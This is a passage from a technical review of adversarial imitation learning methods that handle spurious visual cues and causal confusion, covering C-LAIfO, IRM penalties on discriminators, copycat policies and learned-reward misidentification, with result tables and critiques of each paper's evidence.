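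### C-LAIfO: training the encoder to ignore a transform

*Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2024) extends the method to expert videos with different lighting or colours. Its algorithm, C-LAIfO, adds a *contrastive loss*, which trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered copies of the same frames and different features to copies of other frames.

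For each of N frame stacks in a batch, the method makes two randomly altered copies, giving 2N in total. If copies i and j come from the same stack, the loss for copy i is

$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\eta}}{\sum_{k\ne i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\eta}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors and η is a temperature, set to 1 in the experiments. Take a batch of two stacks that show different poses, with one bright and one dark copy of each. An encoder that represents only pose might give a similarity of 1 to copies of the same stack and 0 to all other pairs, for a loss of 0.55. An encoder that represents only brightness would give 1 to copies with the same brightness and 0 to copies of the same stack, for a loss of 1.55. Training therefore favours pose.

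The encoder trains on altered images from the agent's experience, using gradients from this loss and the critic but not from the discriminator or the policy. It never trains on the expert's images, but if it learns to ignore brightness over a wide enough range, the expert's brighter frames should produce much the same features as the agent's.

C-LAIfO failed even on the easiest mismatch when its encoder was trained without the critic's gradient, probably because the contrastive loss doesn't distinguish a robot's leg from any other visible detail. The critic's gradient makes the encoder also keep information that predicts reward.

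C-LAIfO does not augment the images when it trains the discriminator, because doing so made training unstable. Augmentation helped in block lifting and the 2021 benchmark, where the discriminators processed images directly. C-LAIfO's discriminator instead receives features that should already be insensitive to the transform, so augmentation helps less and still introduces noise.

### Results under changed lighting and colour

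The main tests used 100 expert episodes and six runs per method. In the lighting test, the transform changed only brightness. In a larger mismatch, labelled "Full", it used colour changes including hue, greyscale, blur and inversion. Giammarino and colleagues gave LAIfO and PatchAIL the same transforms as C-LAIfO. The table shows the average final return and its standard deviation.

| Method | Lighting | Full |
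|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 ± 37 | 509 ± 235 |
| LAIfO with the same transforms | 65 ± 63 | 206 ± 210 |
| PatchAIL with the same transforms | 18 ± 6 | 122 ± 67 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28 ± 9 | 31 ± 13 |

The lighting result clearly shows that adding brightness changes to an existing method isn't always enough. It is less certain how much of the gap is due to the contrastive loss. The original LAIfO augments images when training the discriminator, and if the baseline kept that step, it may have had the instability that C-LAIfO avoids.

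The larger mismatch gave less consistent results. C-LAIfO beat LAIfO by about 300 points, or 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, and a standard deviation of 235 suggests that some runs went badly. DisentanGAIL did as poorly here as in Kim and colleagues' tests.

Giammarino and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in the features for skilled and random behaviour in both environments. C-LAIfO's features grouped by behaviour, unlike LAIfO's. However, a two-dimensional plot can miss a small difference in another direction that a discriminator could still use.

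Another experiment combined the imitation reward with a sparse task reward on simulated hand-manipulation tasks, over ten runs. When the colours differed, C-LAIfO scored 160 against LAIfO's 96 at opening a door and 178 against 103 at hammering. At repositioning a pen, the scores were 62 and 59, a difference within the noise. The results show that C-LAIfO used the mismatched videos better than LAIfO did, but they don't show how much the videos helped overall, because no agent was trained on the task reward alone for comparison.

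### Cues that transforms leave alone, and information they erase

The designer has to know which cue to randomise. C-LAIfO performed poorly on a lighting mismatch without augmentation, and also with a general mixture of colour changes, flips and resized crops. Giammarino and colleagues call this reliance on well-chosen augmentation a main limitation. A designer may not notice a scratch on the gripper or a change in the camera's white balance until training has failed.

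The position of an unused block is a bigger problem for C-LAIfO than for an ordinary discriminator with augmentation. None of C-LAIfO's transforms moves the block relative to the rest of the scene, so both altered copies of a frame stack show it in the same place. The loss therefore encourages the encoder to represent the block's position, as in contrastive predictive coding when the decoys come from other episodes. C-LAIfO's experiments didn't include such distractors, but on crowded block lifting the method could easily preserve the cue that did the most harm.

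Transforms can also remove information needed for the task. If random hue changes and greyscale make a red cube and a blue block look alike, the discriminator can't reward lifting the red one rather than the blue one. A flip can make moving left look like moving right, which may be one reason the general mixture did badly. The critic's gradient only partly protects against this, because it preserves what predicts the discriminator's reward, and a discriminator that can't tell the two objects apart won't reward choosing the right one.

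### Images of change instead of appearance

A follow-up, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025), argues that visual randomisation requires a lot of computation and works poorly in conditions it didn't cover. Instead of choosing random transforms, the researchers convert ordinary video into a sparse record of how pixel intensity changes over time, similar to an event camera's output. They report that this works on simulated control and hand-manipulation tasks with visual mismatches.

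If one camera adds a constant amount of brightness to every frame, subtracting successive frames cancels it exactly. Subtraction also removes a still background and, unlike any standard transform, a block that nobody touches. But the cube the robot should lift is also still until the robot touches it, so a discriminator would need some other way to judge the approach. Moving background traffic would remain visible, as would a recoloured gripper, since a dark gripper crossing a light table changes the pixels more than a light one does. Differences in speed could become a stronger cue, because faster movement produces larger changes between frames.

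### Replacing backgrounds and editing scenes

Generative models can make more specific changes than a brightness shift. Some earlier methods use *cycle-consistent* networks to translate the expert's video into the agent's setting. One network converts images from the expert's domain to the agent's, another converts them back, and training penalises any difference between the original image and the one converted back. Giammarino and colleagues describe one method that trains these networks before imitation begins and another that trains them during imitation. They avoid this approach in C-LAIfO because of the computation it requires.

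Translation can recolour a scene without a list of transforms, but it can also add a spurious cue. Only the expert's images are synthetic, so any artefact of the generator distinguishes them from the agent's real images. This is the one-sided alteration described earlier, and passing the agent's images through a similar generator would reduce the difference. The round-trip penalty also encourages the networks to preserve every detail needed to rebuild the original, including spurious cues such as the position of an unused block.

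Background replacement would use a segmentation model to separate the robot and task objects from the rest of the image, and a generator to fill in the rest with random scenery. To avoid creating new cues, the expert's and agent's images would need backgrounds from the same pool, and each background would have to stay fixed across the frames the discriminator receives together.

Such an editor could also move or delete the unused blocks, which would directly target the memorised arrangements. But someone would have to specify which objects matter, as in the 2018 stacking work that hid the robot's arm. An edited block would also need correct shadows and would have to disappear from view whenever the arm passed in front of it.

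Giammarino and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce transforms suited to a particular mismatch, but leave this to future work. A useful first test would use the lifting task and compare ordinary augmentation with edits that randomly move the unused blue and green blocks in both classes. If the discriminator then scored training and held-out demonstrations similarly without TRAIL's constraint, the edits would have removed most of the memorisation.

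## Penalising cues that vary between data sources

When demonstrations come from several people or cameras, differences between them can help identify a spurious cue that the designers did not think to randomise. For example, one operator might hold the elbow high in nearly every demonstration and another only in some, while both lift the block.

### One classifier for every source

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, usually called IRM. Their example is a classifier that separates cows from camels. If 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do, the link between cows and grass varies, so the classifier shouldn't rely on it. It can rely on a cow's shape, which indicates a cow in both countries.

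Each source of data is a *setting* (the paper's word is "environment"). Features are *invariant* if a single classifier built on them is the best possible one in every setting. A discriminator's ideal logit is log(p_E/p_A), so its features are invariant if each feature value has the same log-ratio in every setting. Domain classifiers and gradient reversal instead require each feature value to be equally common in every setting.

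### What the penalty measures

Finding the best classifier separately for every setting, inside a larger training loop, is expensive. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces that search with a penalty. Written for a discriminator with logit ℓ, it minimises

$$\sum_e\left[L_e(\ell)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\ell)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

where L_e is the classification loss in setting e. The first term is ordinary training. In the second, w multiplies every logit, so the derivative measures whether making all the logits slightly larger or smaller would lower the loss in that setting. A rule that is overconfident for one source and underconfident for another has a nonzero derivative in both. The weight λ sets how much this matters.

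The numbers in this example are invented. Two operators record demonstrations, and each operator's data, combined with an equal amount of agent data, form one setting. The rule "elbow high means expert" is right on 90% of frames in the first setting and 70% in the second. The rule "block in the air means expert" is right on 75% in both. Each rule uses the logit that works best on the two settings combined, and the last two columns are sums over both settings.

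| Rule | Setting A | Setting B | Classification loss | Penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow high | 90% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.038 |
| Block in the air | 75% | 75% | 1.12 | 0 |

Under ordinary training, the elbow rule has the lower loss. When λ is 4 or more, the block rule has the lower total loss, even if the elbow rule's logits shrink to reduce its penalty.

The penalty can't detect a cue that works equally well in every data source. If all the operators used a light gripper and the agent's is dark, colour predicts the label perfectly for every source. Once the logits reach ±10, the derivative is about 0.0005 in size and the penalty almost disappears. It also almost disappears for a discriminator that has memorised every recorded starting arrangement, so the penalty could miss both of the cues that Żołna and colleagues planted in block lifting.

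### Adding it to the discriminator

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, add the IRMv1 penalty to the discriminator's cross-entropy loss and leave the rest of GAIL or AIRL unchanged. They extend the cow example by imagining a camera operator rewarded by the classifier. If grass is easier to recognise than cows, the operator may end up filming grass, much as a robot would learn to raise its elbow.

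They also argue that a discriminator without access to actions can pick up a spurious path. Suppose a robot pushes a box across carpet in one setting and a polished floor in another. The distance the box moves depends on both the push and the floor. A discriminator that receives the push as input can judge it directly, but one that receives only positions has to infer it from the movement. Two centimetres of movement means a hard push on carpet but a gentle one on the polished floor, so the same movement is evidence that the push came from the expert in one setting and evidence against it in the other.

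In causal terms, the box's new position is a *collider*, an effect with two causes, and observing it makes the causes informative about each other. This applies to most image discriminators, which don't receive actions. Giving them actions would close the path, but it would also let them use the operator's control style and action size.

### Do old policies count as separate settings?

The method assumes that the discriminator's data come from several settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest meeting this assumption either by pooling demonstrations from different experts or by using an off-policy learner, whose replay memory contains behaviour from many earlier versions of the policy. They write that IRMv1 does not require the settings to be specified explicitly.

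That last claim is hard to accept, because the penalty needs a separate loss for each setting. If the two operators' data are pooled, the elbow rule is right on 80% of frames and its logit is exactly the right size for the pooled data, so its penalty is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that shuffling sources together destroys the information the method needs, and that random subsets of one data set don't count as different settings. *ZIN*, a 2022 method that tries to infer the settings, needs additional information about the data, and the *ZIN* paper derives conditions that must hold for the inference to work.

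Keeping each operator's recordings separate fixes this for pooled demonstrations, provided the operators have similar skill and work at a similar pace. If one operator keeps the block in the air twice as long, lifting also becomes a cue that varies between sources.

Using replayed policies as the data sources causes a worse problem, even when the data are labelled by policy. Suppose the block is in the air in 50% of the expert's frames, 1% of an early policy's and 25% of a later policy's. With equal amounts of expert and agent data, a frame with the block in the air is 98% likely to be the expert's when the agent data come from the early policy, and 67% likely when they come from the later one. A darker agent camera is equally strong evidence in both cases. The penalty would therefore discourage the discriminator from using the lifted block but not the camera cue, the opposite of its purpose.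 It might still suppress the raised elbow, since the agent's elbow also changes during training, but it couldn't distinguish that change from improving skill.

The paper's causal argument is about whether a transition is *optimal* given the state and action, which could well be the same for every policy. But the discriminator's label indicates who produced the transition, so a perfect lift by the agent is still labelled "agent".

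### Navigation and locomotion results

The first experiment is a two-dimensional navigation task. The discriminator takes coordinates as input, and the ten demonstrations pass through different intermediate goals to simulate experts from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four values of λ, from 0.01 to 10, and from 1 to 10 discriminator updates per round. They report a "consistent positive effect". The table gives average returns in thousands. Closer to zero is better, and the expert scored −23.7.

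| Method and updates | No penalty | Best λ | Worst λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, 1 | −26.7 | −22.8 | −25.7 |
| GAIL, 2 | −22.3 | −27.2 | −32.4 |
| GAIL, 5 | −30.3 | −25.3 | −33.1 |
| GAIL, 10 | −33.0 | −29.4 | −36.2 |
| AIRL, 1 | −30.0 | −30.0 | −34.7 |
| AIRL, 2 | −34.2 | −30.9 | −45.4 |
| AIRL, 5 | −42.3 | −33.7 | −43.3 |
| AIRL, 10 | −35.2 | −30.7 | −40.8 |

These numbers don't support the claim. The unpenalised version has the better average in 16 of its 32 comparisons with penalised versions. The best of the four λ values beats the unpenalised version in seven of the eight rows (barely in the fifth), but if the penalty did nothing, the best of four would still win in six or seven rows by chance. Many of the ranges also overlap, because the standard deviations are mostly between 3,000 and 7,000. The best GAIL result came from a run without the penalty.

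The locomotion results are much better. The discriminator again had ten demonstrations, λ was 50, and GAIL used an off-policy learner. The gradient penalty is a more common regulariser that does not use settings.

| Robot | Expert | GAIL | With gradient penalty | With IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4304 | 2163 | 3292 | 4291 |
| HalfCheetah | 9019 | 942 | 1983 | 2353 |
| Hopper | 1710 | 3080 | 2819 | 3316 |
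| Walker2d | 3985 | 3129 | 3076 | 3705 |

IRMv1 also raised the average for AIRL and for an on-policy learner, so the average rose in all 16 comparisons. Some of the gains are small relative to the spread between rollouts, and the Hopper scores are weak evidence about imitation because even plain GAIL gets nearly twice the expert's return. But such a consistent improvement is unlikely to be luck.

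All of these experiments used state vectors, such as joint angles and velocities, rather than camera images, and the locomotion data had no deliberately added spurious cue. The results therefore show that the penalty helped, but not that it removed a shortcut.

### A brake on confidence?

Ovinnikov and Buhmann take the large gains with the off-policy learner as support for their assumption about replayed policies. But the penalty also raised AIRL's score with an on-policy learner, which discards old experience, from 171 to 1422 on Hopper and from 25 to 1362 on Walker2d. The spreads with the penalty are around 1,500 or more, but gains this large still suggest that the penalty helps for some reason other than replay.

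A simpler explanation is that the penalty stops the discriminator from becoming confident. Suppose it classifies every frame correctly, with a logit of ℓ on expert frames and −ℓ on agent frames. In a single setting, the penalty is then

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\ell}{1+e^{\ell}}\right)^2$$

This term is zero at ℓ = 0, peaks at about 0.078λ when ℓ is near 1.3, and then fades. With λ = 50 the peak is 3.9, while the classification loss at ℓ = 0 is only 0.69. A network that starts with small logits would have to get past this peak to become confident, and gradient training would tend to keep its logits near zero instead. This slows the learning of relevant and spurious features alike, and it happens even with only one setting.

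The follow-up by Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, gives this explanation some support. It keeps the experts' data separate instead of pooling them. It also tests the learned reward differently, by freezing it and training a new policy on a robot with altered physics. With altered body mass, AIRL's rewards gave new policies the following returns:

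| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | −3 | 3388 | 4163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3383 | 3335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2046 | 4389 | 4478 |
| Humanoid | 4452 | 1789 | 5108 |

On the first three robots, a smoothness penalty that ignores the settings achieved most or all of the improvement. It did not do so on Humanoid, and IRMv1 also had higher averages than the smoothness penalty when the rewards came from GAIL. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose λ separately for each robot and name sensitivity to λ as the main limitation. They also describe a single noise procedure for all the locomotion demonstrations, so the "experts" look more like random draws from one source than different settings.

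An easy control would be to assign the demonstrations to settings at random. If the gains survived, invariance wouldn't be what produced them.

### Too few settings, and features that aren't linear

IRM can fail even when the settings are real and correctly labelled. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that, in a linear model, IRM needs more settings than there are dimensions of spurious variation. Otherwise, some combination of spurious features can look perfectly stable across the settings.

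For example, suppose the shift in each cue between expert and agent is measured in units of that cue's noise. Elbow height shifts by 2 and speed by 1 for operator A, while elbow height shifts by 1 and speed by 2 for operator B. Each cue varies between operators, but their sum shifts by 3 for both, so a discriminator that uses the sum is not penalised. Adding a third operator with shifts of 2 and −1 would lead to a penalty, because the sum would shift by only 1 for that operator. More spurious dimensions require more operators, and an image of a cluttered table has far more than two such dimensions. Few laboratories have dozens of operators whose habits differ in useful ways.

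Arjovsky and colleagues found that two settings were often enough in their experiments, so some problems may need fewer settings than the linear theorem requires. But with nonlinear features, even many settings may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the spurious features on nearly all the training data, and so has a tiny penalty, but relies on them in settings far enough from those in training. If the correlation reverses there, the predictor can be wrong almost every time. This is a bigger worry for a frozen reward used on a new robot than for a discriminator that keeps retraining on the agent's latest behaviour.

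The shortcut from IRM to IRMv1 creates another problem, because checking only the overall scale of the logits is a weak test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a problem with two binary features. The stable feature matches the label 90% of the time. The spurious one matches it 80% of the time in one training setting and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test. The squared-error loss on the test was 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the version that checks only scale. Adding more training settings, even infinitely many, doesn't fix this.

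All three predictors always choose the same label and differ only in confidence. That difference might be harmless in an ordinary classifier, but it matters in adversarial imitation learning, where the discriminator's confidence is the reward.

Later papers also report weak results for the basic penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 doesn't reliably achieve invariance and overfits when there are few settings. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which covers classifiers trained on data from mixed sources, cites a language study in which IRM brought little improvement over ordinary training.

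### An invariance loss without domain labels

Ovinnikov and Buhmann left images to future work, and their 2024 follow-up used gridworlds and joint states. Nobody appears to have published a test of IRMv1 on an image discriminator in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation* (Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues, 2024), which uses a different loss that doesn't require labels for which setting each frame came from.

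One encoder turns each observation into a "state" code, another turns it into a "noise" code, and a decoder rebuilds the observation from the two. Training makes the codes carry separate information. The method then searches for the small change to the noise code that most alters the state code when the observation is decoded and re-encoded, and it penalises that alteration. GAIL's discriminator and policy both take the state code as input. This resembles augmentation, except that the method searches for the harmful transform instead of taking it from a designer's list.

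The tests used two pendulums, Hopper and one Atari game, *BeamRider*. For the first three, Jabri and colleagues added noise to some of the true state variables and appended noise-free copies, scrambled differently in each domain. An agent could learn from these copies, but what it learned would fail under new scrambling. In *BeamRider*, each domain rotated the frames by a different angle. Demonstrations came from five domains, and the agents then faced five new ones. The method scored higher than plain GAIL and the four alternatives, two of which had domain labels.

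It isn't clear why the useful information ends up in the state code. None of the three encoder losses refers to the task, so they could be just as low if the robot's pose went into the noise code and the domain into the state code. Gradients from the policy or discriminator could determine which code holds the pose, but the paper doesn't say whether they reach the encoder.

The policy also uses the state code, so better scores in new domains could come from a more robust policy rather than a better reward. Giving the code to only the policy network or only the reward network would separate these effects. Rotated frames also don't test the method on unused objects, the most harmful cue in block lifting.

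## Causal confusion in imitating policies and in discriminators

Żołna and colleagues attribute GAIL's difficulties with images largely to "causal confusion in the GAIL discriminator". The term "causal confusion" comes from research on behavioural cloning, which has no discriminator. If the two problems are the same, remedies developed for cloned policies should also work for discriminators.

### The brake light

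*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, and on the road the light stays off until the car brakes.

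*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* defines *causal misidentification*, or causal confusion, as the failure of a cloned policy that misidentifies the causes of the expert's actions. For example, a pedestrian in the road causes a driver to brake, whereas the brake light on the dashboard is an effect of braking. The light still predicts the driver's next action, because it shows that the driver was braking a moment ago and drivers tend to keep braking. Held-out recordings don't expose a policy's reliance on the light, since the light predicts braking equally well there. The correlation breaks only when the policy drives and its own braking controls the light.

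To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five tasks. In MountainCar and Hopper it was an extra number at an unknown position in the state, and in three Atari games it was a symbol drawn on the screen. Policies cloned with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match those cloned without it, or never matched them. All the policies had near-zero error on held-out expert data. In Pong, adding the symbol lowered the held-out error but made the policy play worse.

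They also cite an independent driving study in a realistic video game, where nobody had planted a cue. Giving the policy the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out recordings but nearly doubled its collisions.

### Choosing a causal graph by acting

The remedy trains a separate policy for every guess about the causes. If the observation has n features, a causal graph G is a list of n ones and zeros that marks which features affect the expert's action. A single network f receives the features X, with the unmarked ones set to zero, and the list itself. Training minimises

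$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\text{loss}\big(f([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\big]$$

where A is the expert's action, ⊙ is multiplication feature by feature, and G is drawn at random for each example. The network therefore contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ graphs.

One method for choosing among the graphs picks one, runs its policy for an episode and records the total task reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, and the method favours graphs with high estimated rewards in later episodes. The regression needs only one weight per feature, so the method doesn't have to try every graph. The alternative is to find states where the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and favour the graphs whose policies agree with the answers.

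The recordings alone couldn't show which variables caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action, which was not a cause, shared 0.65. A standard causal test checks whether a variable still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. With those known, all three values fell below 0.03 bits because the past almost completely determines the variables, so the test would have rejected the real causes too.

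Running policies worked within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, and de Haan and colleagues verified that it found the correct graph. For the Atari games, they first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers with an autoencoder meant to give each number a separate meaning. On Pong and UpNDown, the method then performed as well as policies trained with the same autoencoder but without the symbol. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

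### Policies that repeat the last action

A policy that receives several recent frames can often infer the previous action from them, even when no light or symbol shows it. The policy may then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 100 frames and driving for the next 100. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right on all but one frame of the recording, but on the road it never starts moving.

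They looked for copycats in six simulated control tasks by hiding velocities and giving the policy two successive observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. On Hopper, its squared error was about 0.0011 for the cloned policy and 0.0086 for the expert, so the clone's actions were much easier to predict from its past ones. The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six tasks, and the more predictable it was relative to the expert, the worse it tended to perform.

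The proposed remedy trains an adversary on the policy's features rather than using one to supply a reward. An encoder turns recent observations into features e, and a second network predicts the expert's action a_t from e. The adversary is trained to recover the previous action a_{t−1} from e, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. Removing all information about a_{t−1} would also remove much of what predicts a_t, so the adversary receives a_t as an extra input. The encoder is then not trained to remove information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits the total information in e.

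| Task | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | With the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The second observation raised the average score on five of the six tasks, so the extra information usually helped imitation, but much less than it could have. On Hopper, the adversary without the information penalty scored 683, more than twice the score of ordinary cloning with two observations, although its error in predicting the expert's actions on test data was about ten times higher. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement on images was not yet significant.

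### Predicting an action and predicting who acted

| | Cloned policy | GAIL discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The expert's action | Whether the expert or the agent produced the observation |
| Source of the spurious correlation | Past actions affect both the observation and the next action | Recording conditions differ, or a few demonstrations are easy to memorise |
| What shifts | The policy's own actions now determine what it observes | The agent's half of the data changes after every policy update |
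| Does practice correct the error? | Cloning includes no practice | Often, if the agent can change the cue |
| Do held-out demonstrations reveal it? | No | They reveal memorisation, but not a systematic difference |

The comparison supports part of the claim by Żołna and colleagues. Both models fit their training labels with a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and neither training loss penalises this. Żołna and colleagues also argue from causality research that when a model's causes can't be identified from the data, regularisation generally won't identify them, so the designer has to add an assumption. De Haan and colleagues also had to add information, which they got by running policies or questioning the expert. In TRAIL, the added information is the choice of frames that the discriminator must not tell apart.

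The word "causal" fits the discriminator less well than the cloned policy. Things in the scene, such as the pedestrian, cause the expert's action, and a cloned policy can misidentify those causes, but nothing in the image causes the expert label. Who controlled the robot affects how high the cube rises, and the gripper's colour differs because the two sets of recordings were made under different conditions. A discriminator that uses the colour can correctly identify who acted. The error is in treating that as a measure of how well the task is going, so even a perfect causal model of the label could still include the colour. Memorised starting positions are a different problem, because they predict the label only in a finite set of demonstrations.

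Practice also affects the two problems differently. If an agent trained with GAIL waits forever at the green light, its data contain almost no driving. Suppose the car is moving in half the expert's frames and 1% of the agent's. The ideal logit for a moving car is then log(0.5/0.01), or 3.9, so the agent earns a high reward whenever it happens to drive. This reward encourages it to drive more, a correction that cloning lacks. Practice doesn't help when the discriminator relies on the color of the gripper, because the agent can't change that color.

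This may explain why de Haan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about GAIL. On Hopper, GAIL's training curves with and without the previous action did not differ significantly, and they write that "causal confusion is not an issue with GAIL". The agent chooses its own previous action, so it can control this cue. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes, while their method needed tens after behavioral cloning. Their result covers one task with a short state vector. GAIL never did better than chance on their Atari games, so they had no evidence about whether causal confusion affects it when the inputs are images.

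### Were the cloned policies really unharmed?

Behavioural cloning scored about the same on block lifting with and without the unused blocks that made GAIL fail. This result does not clearly separate causal confusion in policies from causal confusion in discriminators, because the blocks were still on the table during evaluation. A cloned policy could have relied on them without scoring lower.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, tested how a cloned policy performed when irrelevant objects were removed from the scene. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The policy was ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a cloning method that predicts a sequence of actions at a time. Six unused cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. ACT completed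 89% of transfers with those cubes present but only 23% without them, although the scene was then visually simpler.

The six cubes had fixed positions and colours, so the policy could use them as landmarks. In block lifting, the unused blocks moved between episodes, which made them poor landmarks, so the cloned policy probably relied on them less. Still, its steady score shows only that the distractors did no harm while they remained in the scene. GAIL failed even with the distractors present, because the discriminator's shortcut had already corrupted the reward during training.

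### GAIL when the nuisance disappears

Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, tested whether agents trained with GAIL also depend on nuisance variables. They used three simulated robots, with state vectors rather than images as input and four expert trajectories per robot. One nuisance variable was the previous action, which they replaced with random noise at test time. The other was a flag that switched on in training when the robot exceeded a certain speed, but stayed off at test time.

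IMPLANT keeps using the discriminator after training. At each step, the agent gets several candidate actions from the policy, runs each one forward in a simulator, and scores the results with the discriminator's reward and the learned value function. It takes the action with the best score, then plans again at the next step.

| Method and nuisance | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
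| GAIL, none | 3506 | 4059 | 3847 |
| GAIL, previous action | 579 | 1367 | 2052 |
| GAIL, speed flag | 1733 | 2492 | 2628 |
| IMPLANT, none | 3633 | 5240 | 4403 |
| IMPLANT, previous action | 1717 | 3890 | 3891 |
| IMPLANT, speed flag | 3642 | 5465 | 4527 |

GAIL's average score fell in all six comparisons. This doesn't contradict the earlier Hopper result, because de Haan and colleagues left the true previous action in the observation while the agent acted. An agent can learn through practice to act well with a nuisance variable present, but this doesn't train it to stop depending on that variable. The behavioural cloning results are uninformative here, because with so few demonstrations it scored only 127 on Hopper even without a nuisance variable.

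The drop shows directly that the policy depended on the nuisance variable, but it provides little evidence about the discriminator, which a GAIL agent doesn't use at test time. Using it there through IMPLANT raised the scores, which suggests that the learned reward still contained useful information. However, Qi and colleagues gave the planner the training simulator, in which the nuisance variable still worked, so the discriminator never had to score whole episodes without it.

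A policy can become confused even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which agents can learn to run right instead of going for the coin, because the coin was always on the right during training. To find out whether a discriminator has the same fault, researchers would have to change the nuisance variable, keep the behaviour the same, and check whether the reward changes.

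### A learned reward without demonstrations

Rewards learned from people's preferences provide a closer comparison, because the confused model is again the reward. In this method, a person chooses the better of two recorded episodes, A and B. The model's reward r should satisfy

$$P(B\text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

which is the discriminator's formula 1/(1+e^−ℓ) with the logit replaced by r(B) − r(A).

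Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons per task. A program picked the preferred option in each comparison using a known true reward, and the model's input contained everything needed to recover that reward. They then used reinforcement learning to optimise either the learned reward or the true one.

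| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failed policies earned more of the learned reward than the good policies, so the reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimizing that reward. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, most recorded spoons approached the mouth from in front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth rather than a smaller distance, so it gave higher reward to moving the spoon behind the person's head. Removing features irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and velocities, greatly improved the reaching policy.

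Tien and colleagues kept each reward fixed while the agent optimised it, so nothing corrected the agent when it left the recorded situations. A GAIL discriminator would have received the spinning episodes, labelled "agent", in its next round of training and could have lowered their reward. A discriminator frozen after training would lose this protection. Preferences also have an advantage, because both episodes in a comparison can come from the same robot and camera, and then the gripper's colour can't predict which one a person prefers.

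### Which policy remedies suit a discriminator?

A discriminator could train with random feature masks, as de Haan and colleagues' policy did, but choosing the best mask would be harder. Testing a policy takes one episode, but testing a reward properly requires training an agent on it, which could take 1,500 episodes per mask on Hopper. Adversarial imitation also lacks the task reward that guided their search.

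A person could instead rank a few dozen recorded agent episodes, and the search could keep the mask whose rewards best match the ranking. Without a ranking, the search could keep a mask that leaves the discriminator no better than chance on early frames but still able to separate expert from agent later. This criterion borrows TRAIL's assumption and would miss the same late cues.

Causal-ACT, Chen and colleagues' proposed remedy for the cube-transfer problem, shows how difficult the search becomes with images. It multiplies the 153,600 outputs of an image encoder by a random mask during training, then searches for the mask with the highest task reward. The table gives success at the full transfer after the unused cubes were removed.

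| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| ACT | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT with the chosen mask | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT with no features masked | 0.02 |
| ACT with varied distractors in training | 0.34–0.91 |

The paper's text gives 0.88 for the chosen mask, but its table lists that figure as the rate of touching the cube. A random mask accounts for a large part of the gain, and varying the distractors in the demonstrations worked even better when they included enough scenes with few cubes. The search probably finds a useful mask rather than the true causes, because no realistic number of test episodes can determine 153,600 separate weights.

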